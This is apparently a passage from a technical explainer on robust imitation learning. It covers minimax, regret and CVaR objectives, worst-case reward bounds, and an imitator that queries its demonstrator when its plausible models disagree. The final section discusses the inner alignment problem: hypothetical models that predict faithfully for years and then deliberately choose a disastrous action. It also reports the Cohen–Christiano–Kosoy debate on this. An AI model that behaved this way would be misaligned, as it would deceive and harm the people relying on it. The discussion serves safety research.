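The average is over the states s that the expert would visit under T, and L measures how far the learner's action probabilities are from the expert's. Agrawal and colleagues call this problem DROIL, an abbreviation that Bashiri and colleagues had already used for a different problem.

The learner has only recordings from the original environment and can't practise, so Agrawal and colleagues let the adversary change the weights of the recorded transitions. A transition gets more weight if the learner's imitation after it is worse than expected. This makes the problem solvable without a simulator, but the adversary can't give weight to a situation that never occurs in the expert's data, such as the parked van in the first crossing example.

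They also prove that if each step's transition probabilities change by at most ρ′, the frequencies of the expert's transitions change by at most ρ′/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor that gives later steps less weight. With ρ′ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this limit is 1, the largest difference possible between two distributions. A very small change in the dynamics may therefore make the bound useless in a long task.

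Agrawal and colleagues tested the method on four simulated walking and running robots, changing properties such as gravity, joint stiffness and motor range. They compared it with behavioural cloning and an earlier robust version of cloning, measuring the average reward over 100 runs. Their method performed best under these changes on three of the robots. On the fourth, HalfCheetah, it did best when stiffness changed but lost more reward than the earlier robust method when damping and friction increased. They suspect this was because they tuned their settings on one of the other robots and used them unchanged for all four, whereas the earlier robust method had settings for each robot. Unlike the tests of the imitation game, these experiments vary what the adversary controls, but the changes were picked by hand and may not be the worst ones.

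Another approach adds a second controller to the imitator. *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning: Layered Control Architecture for Certifiable Autonomy* (Gahlawat, Aboudonia and colleagues, 2025) trains a policy to match the expert's actions and how those actions change between nearby states. While the system runs, an adaptive controller predicts the system's next state, compares the prediction with what happens and corrects for the difference. The proven limit on the gap between learner and expert has one part for the policy and one for the controller. The policy's part, due to imperfect imitation, shrinks roughly in proportion to (log n)/n with n training trajectories, while the controller's part, due to disturbances, doesn't depend on n.

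The experiment used one simulated system with four state variables and 20 training trajectories. The imitator followed the expert well when the model was correct. Model errors and random disturbances made it unstable, and the adaptive controller restored stability. The proof assumes known limits on how sharply the expert's actions can change between nearby states. This assumption constrains much of the unrecorded behaviour that the imitation game lets an adversary choose.

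In 2026, Aboudonia and Hovakimyan extended the design by training the learner for the worst distribution of states within a set distance of the expert's recorded path. In simulation, a drone learned to fly in a circle from ten expert trajectories. Three versions without the new training, including one that flew without disturbances, entered an unsafe region. The new version followed the expert for most of the circle and left the expert's path near the unsafe region.

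The new version also had a penalty for unsafe states, so the comparison doesn't show how much the worst-case training contributed. Aboudonia and Hovakimyan chose the size of the neighbourhood by experiment, because a calculated size would depend on the policy they were trying to learn. Within the neighbourhood, they estimate the expert's actions by extending its recorded behaviour in a straight line, so the training assumes the worst about where the drone might end up but not about what the expert would do there.

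## How much performance the pessimism costs

At the simple crossing, the minimax car always stops and has an expected loss of 1.5 whoever the driver is. If the driver never stops, a car that went slowly would lose only 0.5. The guarantee then adds 1.0 to the loss per approach, tripling it.

Stopping protects against a driver who stops more often than the designers hoped. If she stops on a quarter of her approaches, going slowly has a loss of 1.75, which is 0.25 more than stopping. Stopping can therefore reduce the loss by at most 0.25, but it can increase it by up to 1.0. If these two drivers were the only candidates, stopping would have the lower average loss only if the driver who sometimes stops had a probability above 0.8.

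Pessimism is a better tradeoff in the parked van example. Stopping beside the van increases the loss by 1 if the driver would have driven on and reduces it by 5 if she would have stopped, so stopping has the lower average loss when the chance that she would have stopped exceeds one in six. Designers can't tell whether a tradeoff is good from the value of the game alone, because it measures how large the loss can get, not how much better another policy might have done.

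### Measuring what the decision depends on

Often the easiest remedy is to measure q, the share of approaches on which the driver stops, more accurately. Stopping is better than going slowly only if q is above 0.2. If the designers can show that q is lower, they can rule out drivers with q between 0.2 and 0.25, and going slowly becomes the minimax choice. They don't need a more exact value of q.

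Suppose the equipment now logs stops as well as speed, and she never stops. If approaches are independent, a driver who stopped on 20 per cent of them would go 14 in a row without stopping only 4.4 per cent of the time. Fourteen approaches without a stop therefore put her stopping rate q below 0.2 with 95 per cent confidence. When the equipment recorded only mean speed, the guarantee took hundreds of approaches to improve at all, and the car still stopped every time after ten thousand.

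The actual loss falls much faster than the guaranteed one. The table takes the mean speed to be exactly 1.5:

| Approaches logged, none with a stop | Highest plausible q | Guaranteed loss | Actual loss if she never stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 1.50 | 1.5 |
| 14 | 0.19 | 1.46 | 0.5 |
| 29 | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.5 |
| 59 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

An error in the measured mean would change the guarantee but not the choice between stopping and going slowly, because it shifts both losses by the same amount. If the demonstrator does stop on a quarter of her approaches, the first 14 in the log will almost certainly include a stop, and the car will keep stopping until the designers have better evidence.

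In a larger task it is less obvious what to measure. The designers could start with the worst-case demonstrator that the program finds. If she does something that no real driver seems to do, they can measure how often the real demonstrator does it. They need fresh recordings for this, because the confidence level no longer applies if they reuse the old ones.

### Regret in place of loss

The designers can also change what the learner minimises. The *regret* of a policy is its loss minus the lowest loss that any policy could have had against the same demonstrator. The learner's problem becomes

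min_π̂ max_{π̌ ∈ Ξ} [ L(π̂, π̌) − min_π L(π, π̌) ],

where L(π̂, π̌) is the expected imitation loss of π̂ against π̌. Always stopping has a regret of 1.0 if the driver never stops, because 0.5 was attainable. Always going slowly has a regret of at most 0.25. A mixture does slightly better than either:

| The car | Loss if q = 0 | Loss if q = 0.25 | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| always stops | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
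| always goes slowly | 0.5 | 1.75 | 0.25 |
| goes slowly 80% of the time, otherwise stops | 0.7 | 1.7 | 0.2 |

The mixed policy's regret is 0.2 at both ends of the range and lower in between. Compared with always stopping, it lowers the car's guarantee by 0.2 but gains 0.8 if the driver never stops, which seems a good trade.

Minimising regret leads to a different choice here because some drivers are harder to imitate than others. Even a car given the driver's policy would lose 1.5 if she stopped a quarter of the time, but only 0.5 if she never stopped. A learner that minimises its highest loss chooses its policy to suit the hard driver, with whom it can't do well anyway, and does worse than it could with the easy one. Beside the van, a car given the driver's policy could match her exactly and lose nothing. Loss and regret are then equal, so the learner stops with probability 5/6 whichever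 it minimises.

Subtracting the lowest attainable loss makes the problem harder to solve, though. That loss is a minimum of several linear functions of the demonstrator's probabilities, so subtracting it makes the adversary's payoff convex instead of linear. A convex function has its maximum at a corner of the constraint set. The crossing has two corners, but a large task can have too many to check, and finding the adversary's best response is no longer an ordinary planning problem.

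### The worst few per cent

A learner can also prepare for a group of bad cases instead of the single worst one, but it then needs weights on the possibilities, which the minimax learner does not require.

Suppose the designers consider every q from 0 to 0.25 equally likely. Going slowly then has an average loss of 1.125. Its loss exceeds 1.69 for 5 per cent of the possible drivers, so 1.69 is the *value at risk* at the 95 per cent level. The *conditional value at risk* is the average loss within that worst 5 per cent, here 1.72. Stopping loses 1.5 with every driver, so a car that minimises the conditional value at risk stops. A car that averaged over more than the worst 40 per cent would go slowly.

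The designers can combine the two averages, weighting the overall average by λ and the average of the worst 5 per cent by 1 − λ. The car then goes slowly if λ is above 0.37 and stops if it is below. Both averages are over possible drivers, not single approaches, so a car with a low conditional value at risk can still lose 4 on an individual approach.

### A worst-case reward

Most work on reducing the cost of pessimism concerns uncertainty about the demonstrator's reward, not her behaviour. In 2007, Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, described a game in which the learner picks a policy π and an adversary picks the reward weights w:

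v* = max_π min_w [ w · μ(π) − w · μ_E ].

Here μ(π) and μ_E are the feature expectations of the learner and the expert. The weights are nonnegative and sum to 1. The learner may mix policies by drawing one at random at the start. The adversary chooses the reward under which the learner does worst relative to the expert, who is the benchmark regardless of how well she performs.

The value v* is never negative. By the minimax theorem, it is the same if the adversary chooses w first. The learner then knows the reward and can pick the best policy for it, which can't score lower than the expert's. So the learner has a policy that does at least as well as the expert under every allowed reward.

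The pessimistic learner may do better than the demonstrator. Suppose that, in the first version of the crossing, with a pedestrian on 40 per cent of approaches, a careless driver gives way to three pedestrians out of four and stops needlessly at one empty kerb in six. If the two features are giving way to a pedestrian and passing an empty kerb, counted per approach, her feature expectations are 0.3 and 0.5. A car that always does the right thing reaches 0.4 and 0.6, so it beats her by 0.1 whatever the weights are, and v* is 0.1. Pessimism loses no performance in this example. A learner that matches her feature expectations, as Abbeel and Ng's does, would copy her lapses. Syed and Schapire point out that the guarantee for feature matching works in both directions, so the learner can do neither much worse nor much better than the expert.

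The improvement depends on knowing that both features are good. If the designers aren't sure, they can list each feature twice, once with its sign reversed. The adversary can then penalise a departure from the expert in either direction, so the learner's safest course is again to match her.

To solve the game, a program starts with equal weights and plans the best policy for them. It then moves weight towards the features on which that policy compares worst with the expert, and repeats. The final policy is a random draw from the policies of all the rounds. With k features, the number of rounds needed grows like ln k, compared with k ln k for Abbeel and Ng's method. For 100 features, that is roughly 5 versus 460, before constant factors. Without an expert, the program can set μ_E to zero and maximise its score under the least favourable weights.

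### How loose a worst-case bound can be

We can use the same worst-case reasoning to judge an existing policy. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to bound how far a policy's score falls short of the best possible under the expert's unknown reward. If the expert acts optimally and the absolute values of the reward weights add up to 1, the worst reward puts all its weight on the feature for which the learner and expert differ most, so the shortfall is at most that difference.

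An experiment tested this bound on a simulated highway with three policies and one demonstration of 100 steps. The demonstrator avoided collisions and changed lanes at random. The first policy also avoided collisions but preferred the right-hand lane, the second ignored other cars, and the third tried to hit them.

| Policy | Collisions | Worst-case bound | 95% value-at-risk bound |
|---|---|---|---|
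| Safe, prefers the right lane | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
| Ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
| Tries to hit other cars | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

The worst-case bound ranks the only safe policy last, behind the one that causes crashes on purpose. A car is always in some lane but seldom in a collision, so the feature on which the safe policy differs most from the demonstrator is how often it drives in the right lane. The worst case is therefore a demonstrator who cares only about lanes. One demonstration is hardly evidence for that, but the bound does not depend on how likely each reward is.

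The last column comes from a method that does. The program draws many random rewards, favouring those under which the demonstrator's actions were good choices. For each reward, it computes how far the policy falls short of the best policy for that reward. It then reports a figure slightly above the 95th percentile of these shortfalls, to allow for the limited number of draws. The resulting figures rank the three policies correctly.

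Brown and Niekum also ran tests on 200 random 9-by-9 grids with eight types of terrain. Across a range of policies, the value-at-risk bounds were often four times tighter than the worst-case bound. They made a separate comparison with a confidence bound based on Syed and Schapire's analysis, which uses an inequality like Hoeffding's:

| Demonstrations | 95% value-at-risk bound | Hoeffding-style bound |
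|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 142.59 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 63.77 |
| 9 | 0.13 | 47.53 |

By their calculation, the Hoeffding-style bound needs 23,146 demonstrations to reach the 0.94 that the other method gives after one. On these grids, rewards differ by at most 1 per step and later steps count for less, so the shortfall can never exceed 10, which makes all three figures in the last column correct but uninformative.

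The value-at-risk method also needs fewer demonstrations to show that the learner has seen enough. In *Toward Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Robot Learning from Demonstration* (2017), Brown and Niekum gave a learner up to three demonstrations of a small navigation task. After two, the value-at-risk bounds were all below 0.0074. The worst-case bound still required the third demonstration, even though that demonstration gave the learner no new information about the reward.

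But the tighter bound relies on a model of the demonstrator. It held on 98 per cent of the grids in the comparison, while the Hoeffding-style bound held on all of them. In another test, the demonstrator acted at random on a fifth of her steps. When her assumed competence was set close to perfect, the bound was often below the true shortfall. A lower setting gave a bound that was accurate and tighter than the worst case. Brown and Niekum left the choice of setting for later work, so a designer with one unfamiliar demonstrator has to guess it.

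### Balancing the average and the tail

Brown and Niekum's bound evaluates a policy but is hard to use for finding one. Optimising the value at risk is NP-hard, meaning that no fast general method is known, and the measure ignores how bad the cases beyond its threshold are. The Bayesian robust optimisation of Brown and colleagues, known as BROIL, uses the conditional value at risk instead. The learner solves

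max_π λ · E[ψ(π, R)] + (1 − λ) · CVaR_α[ψ(π, R)].

R is the unknown reward, with probabilities inferred from the demonstrations, and ψ(π, R) is the score of policy π under that reward. CVaR_α is the average of the lowest 1 − α fraction of scores, such as the lowest 5 per cent when α is 0.95. The learner maximises its average score when λ = 1 and CVaR_α when λ = 0. For a finite task, this optimisation is a linear program, and Brown and colleagues solved problems with thousands of states in a few hundred seconds on a laptop.

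Their first experiment had no demonstrations, only prior beliefs about costs. A factory machine ages through four states, and in each state the owner can replace parts or do nothing. Doing nothing is cheap on average, but the chance that it will be very expensive grows as the machine ages. They drew 2,000 possible sets of costs and set α to 0.99. With λ = 1, the learner never replaced anything. With λ = 0, it sometimes replaced parts in the second and third states and always did so in the fourth. Intermediate values gave policies in between, and giving up a little average score greatly improved the score in the tail.

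The second experiment used a grid of white and red cells with an exit in the bottom right corner. One demonstration suggested that white was better than red, but not by how much, and it never included the top right, where the shortest way out goes through red cells. Brown and colleagues again drew 2,000 rewards, now with α at 0.95, and tried two definitions of ψ.

When ψ was the learner's score minus the demonstrator's, the learner avoided red entirely for λ below 0.1. Its policy changed at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7, becoming more willing to take the shortcut each time. When ψ was just the learner's own score, even the most cautious learner took a shortcut through one red cell. Some of the sampled rewards heavily penalized white cells too, so a long detour would score badly under them. A learner that is cautious about its total score may therefore still enter unfamiliar cells.

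The BROIL experiments also included LPAL, a later algorithm by Syed and others that uses the fully adversarial approach. LPAL avoided red, but because it also aims to match the demonstrator's feature counts exactly, its policy was so random that it didn't always reach the exit quickly. BROIL performed better than LPAL and maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, both on average and in the tail.

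No other policy could have had a better weighted total than BROIL's in that comparison, because Brown and colleagues scored every policy on the inferred distribution of rewards, using the two quantities that BROIL optimises. The comparison measures how much worse the other methods do if the inferred distribution is right, but it can't show that BROIL would do better with a real demonstrator whose reward the distribution had missed.

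### Regret over rewards

Zhou and Li (2023), in *PAGAR*, apply regret to the candidate rewards directly. The name stands for Protagonist Antagonist Guided Adversarial Reward. The protagonist is the learner's policy, and the antagonist is the best policy for whichever reward the adversary picks. For a set R of candidate rewards, the learner solves

min_π max_{r ∈ R} [ max_{π′} U_r(π′) − U_r(π) ],

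where U_r(π) is the score of π under r.

Their worked example has a start state, a goal state and five time steps. The expert goes to the goal at once and stays there. One candidate reward gives 4 per step everywhere, and another gives 0 at the start and 5 at the goal. The expert scores 20 under both, and under any mixture of them, and no policy can score more, so the demonstration is equally consistent with both. A learner that optimises only the first reward may never move, because every policy scores 20 under it. Under the second reward, staying put has a regret of 20, and moving with probability one half at each step has a regret of 4.7. Moving at once has zero regret under every candidate.

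The advantage of minimising regret is clearer if we add a third candidate that also fits the demonstration, a reward of zero everywhere. The worst-case score of every policy is now 0, so a learner that maximises its worst-case score has no reason to prefer one policy to another. The learner that minimises regret is unaffected, because every policy has zero regret under the zero reward. Subtracting the expert's score, as Syed and Schapire do, would have the same effect here because the expert is optimal under all the candidates, but the two methods differ when she isn't.

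Zhou and Li also prove that minimising the maximum regret can avoid failure even if some candidate rewards are misleading. They call a reward aligned with the task if all high-scoring policies succeed and all low-scoring ones fail, perhaps with an uncertain range in between. The proof assumes that, under every aligned candidate, the gap in score between the succeeding and failing groups is wide compared with the spread within each group. It also assumes that some policy succeeds under all aligned candidates and has a regret smaller than the gap under the misleading ones. That policy's regret is then smaller than the gap under every candidate, so the same must be true of the policy with the lowest maximum regret, which is the one the learner chooses. A failing policy would have a regret at least as large as the gap under an aligned reward, so the learner's policy can't fail.

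Zhou and Li recognise that designers can't check these conditions without knowing which rewards are aligned. The method would fail if the set contained both a reward and its exact opposite, since no policy does well under both. They therefore admit only rewards under which the demonstrations score well, which seems reasonable but leaves the conditions unverified. They report that a neural-network version outperformed competing methods on more complex tasks with few demonstrations.

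ROIL, the method of Doko and colleagues, minimises regret against both a worst-case expert and a worst-case reward, so it takes each exit half the time in their two-exit example. If the good exit is worth 1 more than the bad one, a learner that always takes the same exit can fall short of the expert by 1, because in the worst case the expert takes the other exit and that exit is the good one. Choosing at random limits the shortfall to 0.5 on average. However, changing the objective can't make up for information missing from the constraint set.

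### What the demonstrator could have done

All of these methods need a set of plausible rewards, and that set depends on what the learner assumes the demonstrator could do. Suppose the driver has poor brakes and rolls slowly past a waiting pedestrian. If the learner assumes she could have stopped, it will conclude that she didn't want to. If it assumes she could only roll slowly or go fast, it will conclude that she preferred rolling slowly to going fast, and will leave open whether she would rather have stopped.

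Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, call the behaviours open to a demonstrator her *choice set*. They work with robot arms for people with disabilities, who often can't make the arm do what they want. In their example, a user wants to carry a cup of coffee upright but can't avoid spilling at least three quarters of it. If the robot compares the user's movement with every movement the arm can make, it concludes that the user wanted to spill the coffee.

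They ask which way a robot should err, since it will never know the choice set exactly. For the analysis, they assume that the user always makes the best available choice. If the robot overestimates the choice set, it rules out too many rewards, and in the worst case it becomes certain of a wrong one. If it underestimates the set, it rules out too few. In the worst case, its assumed set contains only the demonstration, which is then the best choice under every reward, so the robot learns nothing. They therefore call underestimating the risk-averse error, meaning that it leaves the robot less confident than if it knew the true choice set.

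The guarantees for pessimistic learners assume that the demonstrator's true reward is among the candidates. Underestimating what she could do never removes it, because a demonstration that was the best of a large set is also the best of any smaller set that contains it, but overestimating what she could do can remove it. Underestimating also lowers performance, because it leaves more candidate rewards for the adversary to choose from.

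Waiting for the user to reveal the whole choice set is too slow. In one calculation, Jonnavittula and Losey consider a user who can tilt the cup or turn it over completely, and nearly always picks the better option. Even after 50 demonstrations, the chance that the robot has seen the cup turned over is at most 29 per cent. Their robot instead generates alternatives that are noisier or simpler than what the user did, and assumes the user could have done those too.

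In a test of this, ten students used a joystick to give three to five demonstrations of each of three tasks, including carrying coffee while a coupling in the controls made the cup tilt. The robot estimated the intended reward more accurately than a robot that assumed the students could do anything, and its movements came closer to what the students wanted. The sample is small, but the comparison is direct because the experimenters knew the intended reward and had made it impossible to demonstrate.

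### Avoiding harmless novelty

The most common objection to worst-case methods is that they make a learner avoid things that are new but harmless. Brown and colleagues give the examples of a robot that won't cross red flooring in case it is lava and a self-driving car that never merges onto a busy highway. The objection has some force in any rich environment, where something is nearly always new and a car that brakes for every unfamiliar object would be braking much of the time.

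Defenders of pessimism can reply that too much caution causes only mild failures. A car that stops too often wastes time, but its designers will notice and can record more driving, whereas a car that fails to stop may kill someone before anybody learns of the mistake. The result on choice sets is similar, since the cautious robot at worst learns nothing, while the overconfident one becomes certain of something false.

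But whether a minimax learner acts cautiously depends on its loss function. If the designers swapped the penalties for being too fast and too slow at the simple crossing, the minimax car would go fast on every approach, with a guaranteed loss of 0.5. If standing still is dangerous, as it is on a motorway, and the loss function leaves this out, the learner will stand still and get hit from behind, even though its guarantee is valid. Similarly, a robot that learns nothing from its user is safe only if its default behavior is safe.

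Mild failures also add up. If the driver at the simple crossing never stops, the minimax car's total loss over a thousand approaches is 1,000 more than necessary, as much as 125 of the worst mismatches in the table. The reply works well for the parked van, where a needless stop does far less harm than a missed one. It is much weaker at the simple crossing, where the designers would do better to log fourteen approaches or minimise regret, unless the car can hand the decision back to the driver, so that its caution causes interruptions instead of needless stops.

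## An imitator that asks when plausible demonstrators disagree

Cohen and colleagues describe an imitator that can defer to the demonstrator when its plausible models of her disagree. It starts with no recordings of her and learns from the choices she makes when it defers.

### The rule, step by step

The designers choose a finite or countably infinite list of models of the demonstrator. Each model π is a complete policy that may depend on everything that has happened so far. It gets a *prior weight* w(π) above zero, and the weights add up to 1. The imitator then repeats four steps.

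1. It updates the weights by Bayes' rule, using only the steps at which the demonstrator chose. The new weight, called the *posterior*, is proportional to w(π) times the probabilities that π gave to her choices. The imitator's own actions don't count, because they are no evidence about her.
2. It ranks the models by posterior weight and forms the *top set*. A model belongs to this set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all models ranked above it. The designers choose α, a small positive number.
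3. It gives each action the lowest probability that any model in the top set gives it.
4. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability θ, it makes a *query*, and the demonstrator picks the action.

Suppose four models have weights of 0.60, 0.30, 0.08 and 0.02, and α is 0.05. The model with weight 0.08 is in the top set because its weight is about 8 per cent of 0.98, the combined weight of the first three models. The model with weight 0.02 is excluded, but an α of 0.01 would include it. With a smaller α, the imitator has to allow for more models, so it asks more often.

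Suppose that two models remain at the crossing. One gives the driver a probability of 0.9 of stopping and 0.1 of driving on, and the other gives 0.6 and 0.4. The car stops with probability 0.6, drives on with probability 0.1 and asks with probability 0.3. If the first model is right, the car ends up driving on with probability 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.13, because the driver sometimes chooses to drive on when asked. If the second is right, the car ends up stopping with probability 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.78. Both probabilities are 1.3 times the driver's own. In general, as long as the true model is in the top set, no action is more than 1 + θ times as likely as it is for the demonstrator, where θ is the probability of asking. The theorems about the course of events depend on this inequality.

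Each answer also helps the car decide between the models. If both start with a weight of 0.5 and the driver stops when asked, the first model's weight rises to 0.6. If she drives on, it falls to 0.2. With α at 0.005 and the first model true, the second typically drops out after about 24 queries, spread over about 80 approaches. The car then has only one model left and never asks again. If unlucky answers eliminate the true model instead, the mistake is permanent, because only a query could reveal it.

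### Acting without a second chance

Most theory of imitation assumes that the task comes in episodes and that the learner can start afresh after each one. Cohen and colleagues report that, in this setting, Judah and others cut the number of labelled actions needed by asking for them, from the order of T³/ε to T log(T³/ε), where T is the length of an episode and ε is the tolerated error. For T = 100 and ε = 0.01, this reduces the number from 100 million to about 1,800, ignoring constant factors.

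A car has resets if it is replaced after every crash, but not if it exists only once. When a world has no resets, designers can sometimes let the imitator practise in a simulation of it, but the simulation must be accurate. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a sales representative who writes to potential clients. Nobody can restart a relationship with a client, and no simulation would correctly predict what every client wants.

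Without resets, the imitator's errors have to be small from the first step, because mistakes can compound, as in behavioural cloning, and no restart undoes them. The imitator keeps its errors small by asking the demonstrator very often at first and less often later, so its training gradually turns into deployment without ever formally ending.

### Five theorems

All five theorems assume *realizability*, which here means the demonstrator's true policy is on the list. In the bounds, w is that policy's prior weight, |A| is the number of actions and θₜ is the query probability at step t.

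Theorem 1 limits the queries:

E[ Σₜ θₜ³ ] ≤ s, where s = |A| α⁻³ (24/w + 12).

The sum runs over all future steps, so the query probability must approach zero, but the total number of queries may still grow without limit. For example, if θₜ fell like 1/√t, the sum of the cubes would be finite, but the expected number of queries in t steps would grow like 2√t. In general, the theorem implies that the expected number of queries in t steps is at most t^(2/3) s^(1/3). The cube appears because the proof first bounds the squared disagreement between models on the observed actions, and the imitator observes the demonstrator's action only with probability θₜ.

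Theorem 2 concerns the top set:

P( the true model is in the top set at every step ) ≥ 1 − α/w.

The reciprocal of the true model's posterior weight starts at 1/w and cannot rise on average. Because it is also positive, the probability that it ever grows by a factor of w/α, which would bring the weight down to α, is at most α/w. As long as the weight stays above α, the model is in the top set, because the weights sum to 1. If α is a hundredth of w, the true model therefore stays in the top set forever with probability at least 99 per cent.

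Call this event E. Theorem 3 states that, given E, the imitator's own action probabilities converge to the demonstrator's, and the sum of the cubed differences has an expected value of at most s/(1 − α/w). The proof uses the fact that the imitator never overestimates an action's probability when the true model is in the top set. Its underestimates therefore sum to exactly θₜ, which Theorem 1 bounds.

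The last two theorems compare whole courses of events. They require that the environment and the demonstrator react to an action in the same way whoever chose it. Theorem 4 uses the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which is the average logarithm of how much likelier a course of events is under the imitator than under the demonstrator. Given E, the divergence after t steps is at most

α⁻¹ |A|^(1/3) (24/w + 12)^(1/3) t^(2/3) / (1 − α/w)² − log(1 − α/w).

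This grows more slowly than t, so the divergence per step tends to zero.

Theorem 5 is the safety result. Let B be any event in the first t steps, such as a collision, and let p be its probability if the demonstrator had acted throughout. Then

P( B and E ) ≤ t²s / [ log( t²s / 27p ) − 3 log log( 1 + t^(2/3) s^(1/3) / 3p^(1/3) ) ]³.

The bound approaches zero as p does. Cohen and colleagues stress that this holds however bad the event is, whereas earlier guarantees assumed a limit on the possible loss. They argue that a rise in probability from one in a billion to 1 per cent should worry us far more than a rise from 1 to 2 per cent, because people keep devastating events rare for good reason. But the bound falls very slowly. Once p is tiny, it must be raised to its tenth power to make the bound about 1,000 times smaller.

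### The travel agency

Cohen and colleagues tested the imitator on a small simulated problem. An employee of a travel agency sends restaurant requirements for three clients. For each request, she answers yes or no to four questions, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. She answers at random, with a fixed probability of yes for each client and question. Each of these 12 probabilities is 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so there are 3¹² = 531,441 possible models, all with the same prior weight. A client quits if some other set of probabilities explains the recommendations more than 100 times better than the client's own tastes do, so a client who always wants a star quits the first time one is missing.

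With α at 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator made an average of 487 queries over 32,768 steps, with a spread of 53 across 20 random seeds. No client quit. Since a request arrives on three steps out of eight, the employee handled about 4 per cent of them herself.

The imitator was extremely cautious in this test. After 1,000 steps of one run, the best model gave one set of four answers for the second client a probability of 0.222. The imitator used 0.111 because another model gave one of those answers a different probability, even though that model was about four million times less likely than the best one.

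This is encouraging, but the true policy was on the list, all its probabilities had one of three known values, and the model class had a simple structure. The test also didn't include a less cautious imitator for comparison, so we don't know how many clients one would have lost.

### How rare an event has to be

For this test, the bound s in Theorem 1 is

17 × 10⁴² × (24 × 531,441 + 12) ≈ 2 × 10⁵⁰.

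There are 17 actions because the employee can also do nothing. No query probability can exceed 1, so even without the theorem, the sum of the cubes over 32,768 steps cannot exceed 32,768. The theorem would restrict the queries only after about 2 × 10⁵⁰ steps. In the simulation, 487 queries were enough.

Theorem 5 inherits this number. Its bound comes from a slightly sharper inequality in the proof, and setting that inequality's right-hand side to 1 gives a simple threshold. The theorem excludes nothing unless

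p < exp( −t^(2/3) s^(1/3) ).

The exponent is the proven limit on the expected number of queries. The table gives the threshold for 32,768 steps as 1 in 10 to the power k:

| Problem | α | Chance that the true model ever drops out, at most | s | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel agency, as tested | 10⁻¹⁴ | 5 in a billion | 2 × 10⁵⁰ | 3 × 10¹⁹ |
| Travel agency, larger α | 1.9 × 10⁻⁸ | 1% | 3 × 10³¹ | 1.4 × 10¹³ |
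| Crossing with two models | 0.005 | 1% | 1 × 10⁹ | 440,000 |

In the travel agency, even the least likely course of events that can happen at all has a probability of about 1 in 10^102,000. Even that is far too likely for Theorem 5 to apply, so the theorem limits only events that the employee would never cause. The minimum rule alone protects against those, because the imitator gives an action probability zero whenever the true model does, as long as the true model is in the top set. This covers the client who always wants a star, but not clients who leave because the mixture of restaurants is slightly wrong.

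Much of the gap seems to come from the proof rather than the method. The inequality with 1 + θ allows an action's probability to double at a step where the imitator is certain to ask, even though the demonstrator then chooses the action and no action becomes more likely. Cohen and colleagues call the dependence on α unfortunate and don't know whether a better rate is possible. With α proportional to w, the bounds grow like 1/w⁴.

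One suggestion is to let the demonstrator act alone for an initial period and use the resulting posterior as the new prior. If half of the models mispredict her action at each step, the true model's weight roughly doubles each time. The initial period doesn't help if the wrong models each make their first mistake at a different, late step.

### A demonstrator who isn't on the list

Suppose the driver at the crossing stops 75 per cent of the time, but the imitator's list contains only two models, one that stops 90 per cent of the time and one that stops 60 per cent of the time. After about fifty queries, the imitator will have eliminated one of them, and about two times in three it keeps the 60 per cent model. In that case the car drives on at 40 per cent of its approaches, although the driver would have done so at only 25 per cent. Either way, the imitator never asks again, because it asks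 only when its models disagree and it has only one left.

Cohen and colleagues concede that realizability is infeasible in many settings. In theory the list could contain every program that computes a policy, with more weight on shorter programs, and a limit on running time would make the imitator computable. But a longer list means a smaller w for the true model, and the designers have to choose α well below w without knowing what w is. Cohen and colleagues recommend setting α a few orders of magnitude below w, but say they can offer no general guidance on estimating w. They hope the imitator would also be safe if the list contained a good approximation to the demonstrator and that approximation rarely caused bad events. In the example, the car would then be as safe as the approximation but not as safe as the driver.

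### Models that predict well and then deviate

A wrong model need not be wrong in an obvious way. It could predict the demonstrator perfectly for years and then, at a critical moment, assign a high probability to something disastrous. AI safety researchers worry about such models because a program that is good at predicting people may contain a planning process with goals of its own. They call the general difficulty the *inner alignment problem*: training can select a model that performs well but aims at something else. On the AI Alignment Forum, michaelcohen (2021), in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, presented an early version of the imitator as an answer. (The name is Michael Cohen's user name.)

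While the true model is in the top set, a deviating model can only lower the imitator's probabilities, so it can't make the imitator do anything that the true model rules out. It can at most cause a query, and the demonstrator's answer then counts as evidence against it. Each deviation therefore takes some of the demonstrator's time, and most of the debate under the post was about how much.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described a hard case in the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely models, one of them right, and 1,000 decisions. On one decision, which nobody can identify in advance, all 999 wrong models predict the same disastrous action. On every other decision, exactly one wrong model disagrees with the rest. Because one model always disagrees and might be right, the imitator has to ask every time. The number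 of queries therefore grows like 1/w, where w is the prior probability of the right model. Christiano thought that if the models are computer programs, w is probably below 2 to the power −10¹⁴.

Cohen accepted the conclusion and added that the proven bound was even worse, but thought the case unrealistic. Cohen argued that most wrong models are wrong in ordinary ways, and that early observations would eliminate at least half of them at a time. Only models that deviate on purpose would remain, so the number of queries would depend on their combined weight relative to the true model's. Cohen expected this ratio to be manageable because a deviating model has to predict what the demonstrator would do and also compute when to deviate, so the predicting part alone should be a simpler program. Christiano replied that a part isn't always simpler than the whole, since a short program can generate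 a long one and run it. If the simplest deviating model were 100 bits shorter than the true model, around 2¹⁰⁰ deviating models would be at least as simple as the true one.

Vanessa Kosoy, who had worked on similar methods, sketched an algorithm that makes the ratio explicit. It assumes two possible actions and models that involve no chance. The true model has a prior weight of at least δ, and all the malign models together weigh at most ε. The imitator takes the action that has more weight behind it if the lead is greater than ε, or if no remaining model predicts the other action. Otherwise it asks. At first, every query eliminates about half of the remaining weight. Once the total is down to around ε, every query eliminates at least one model of weight δ or more. The number of queries is therefore of the order of

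log(1/ε) + ε/δ.

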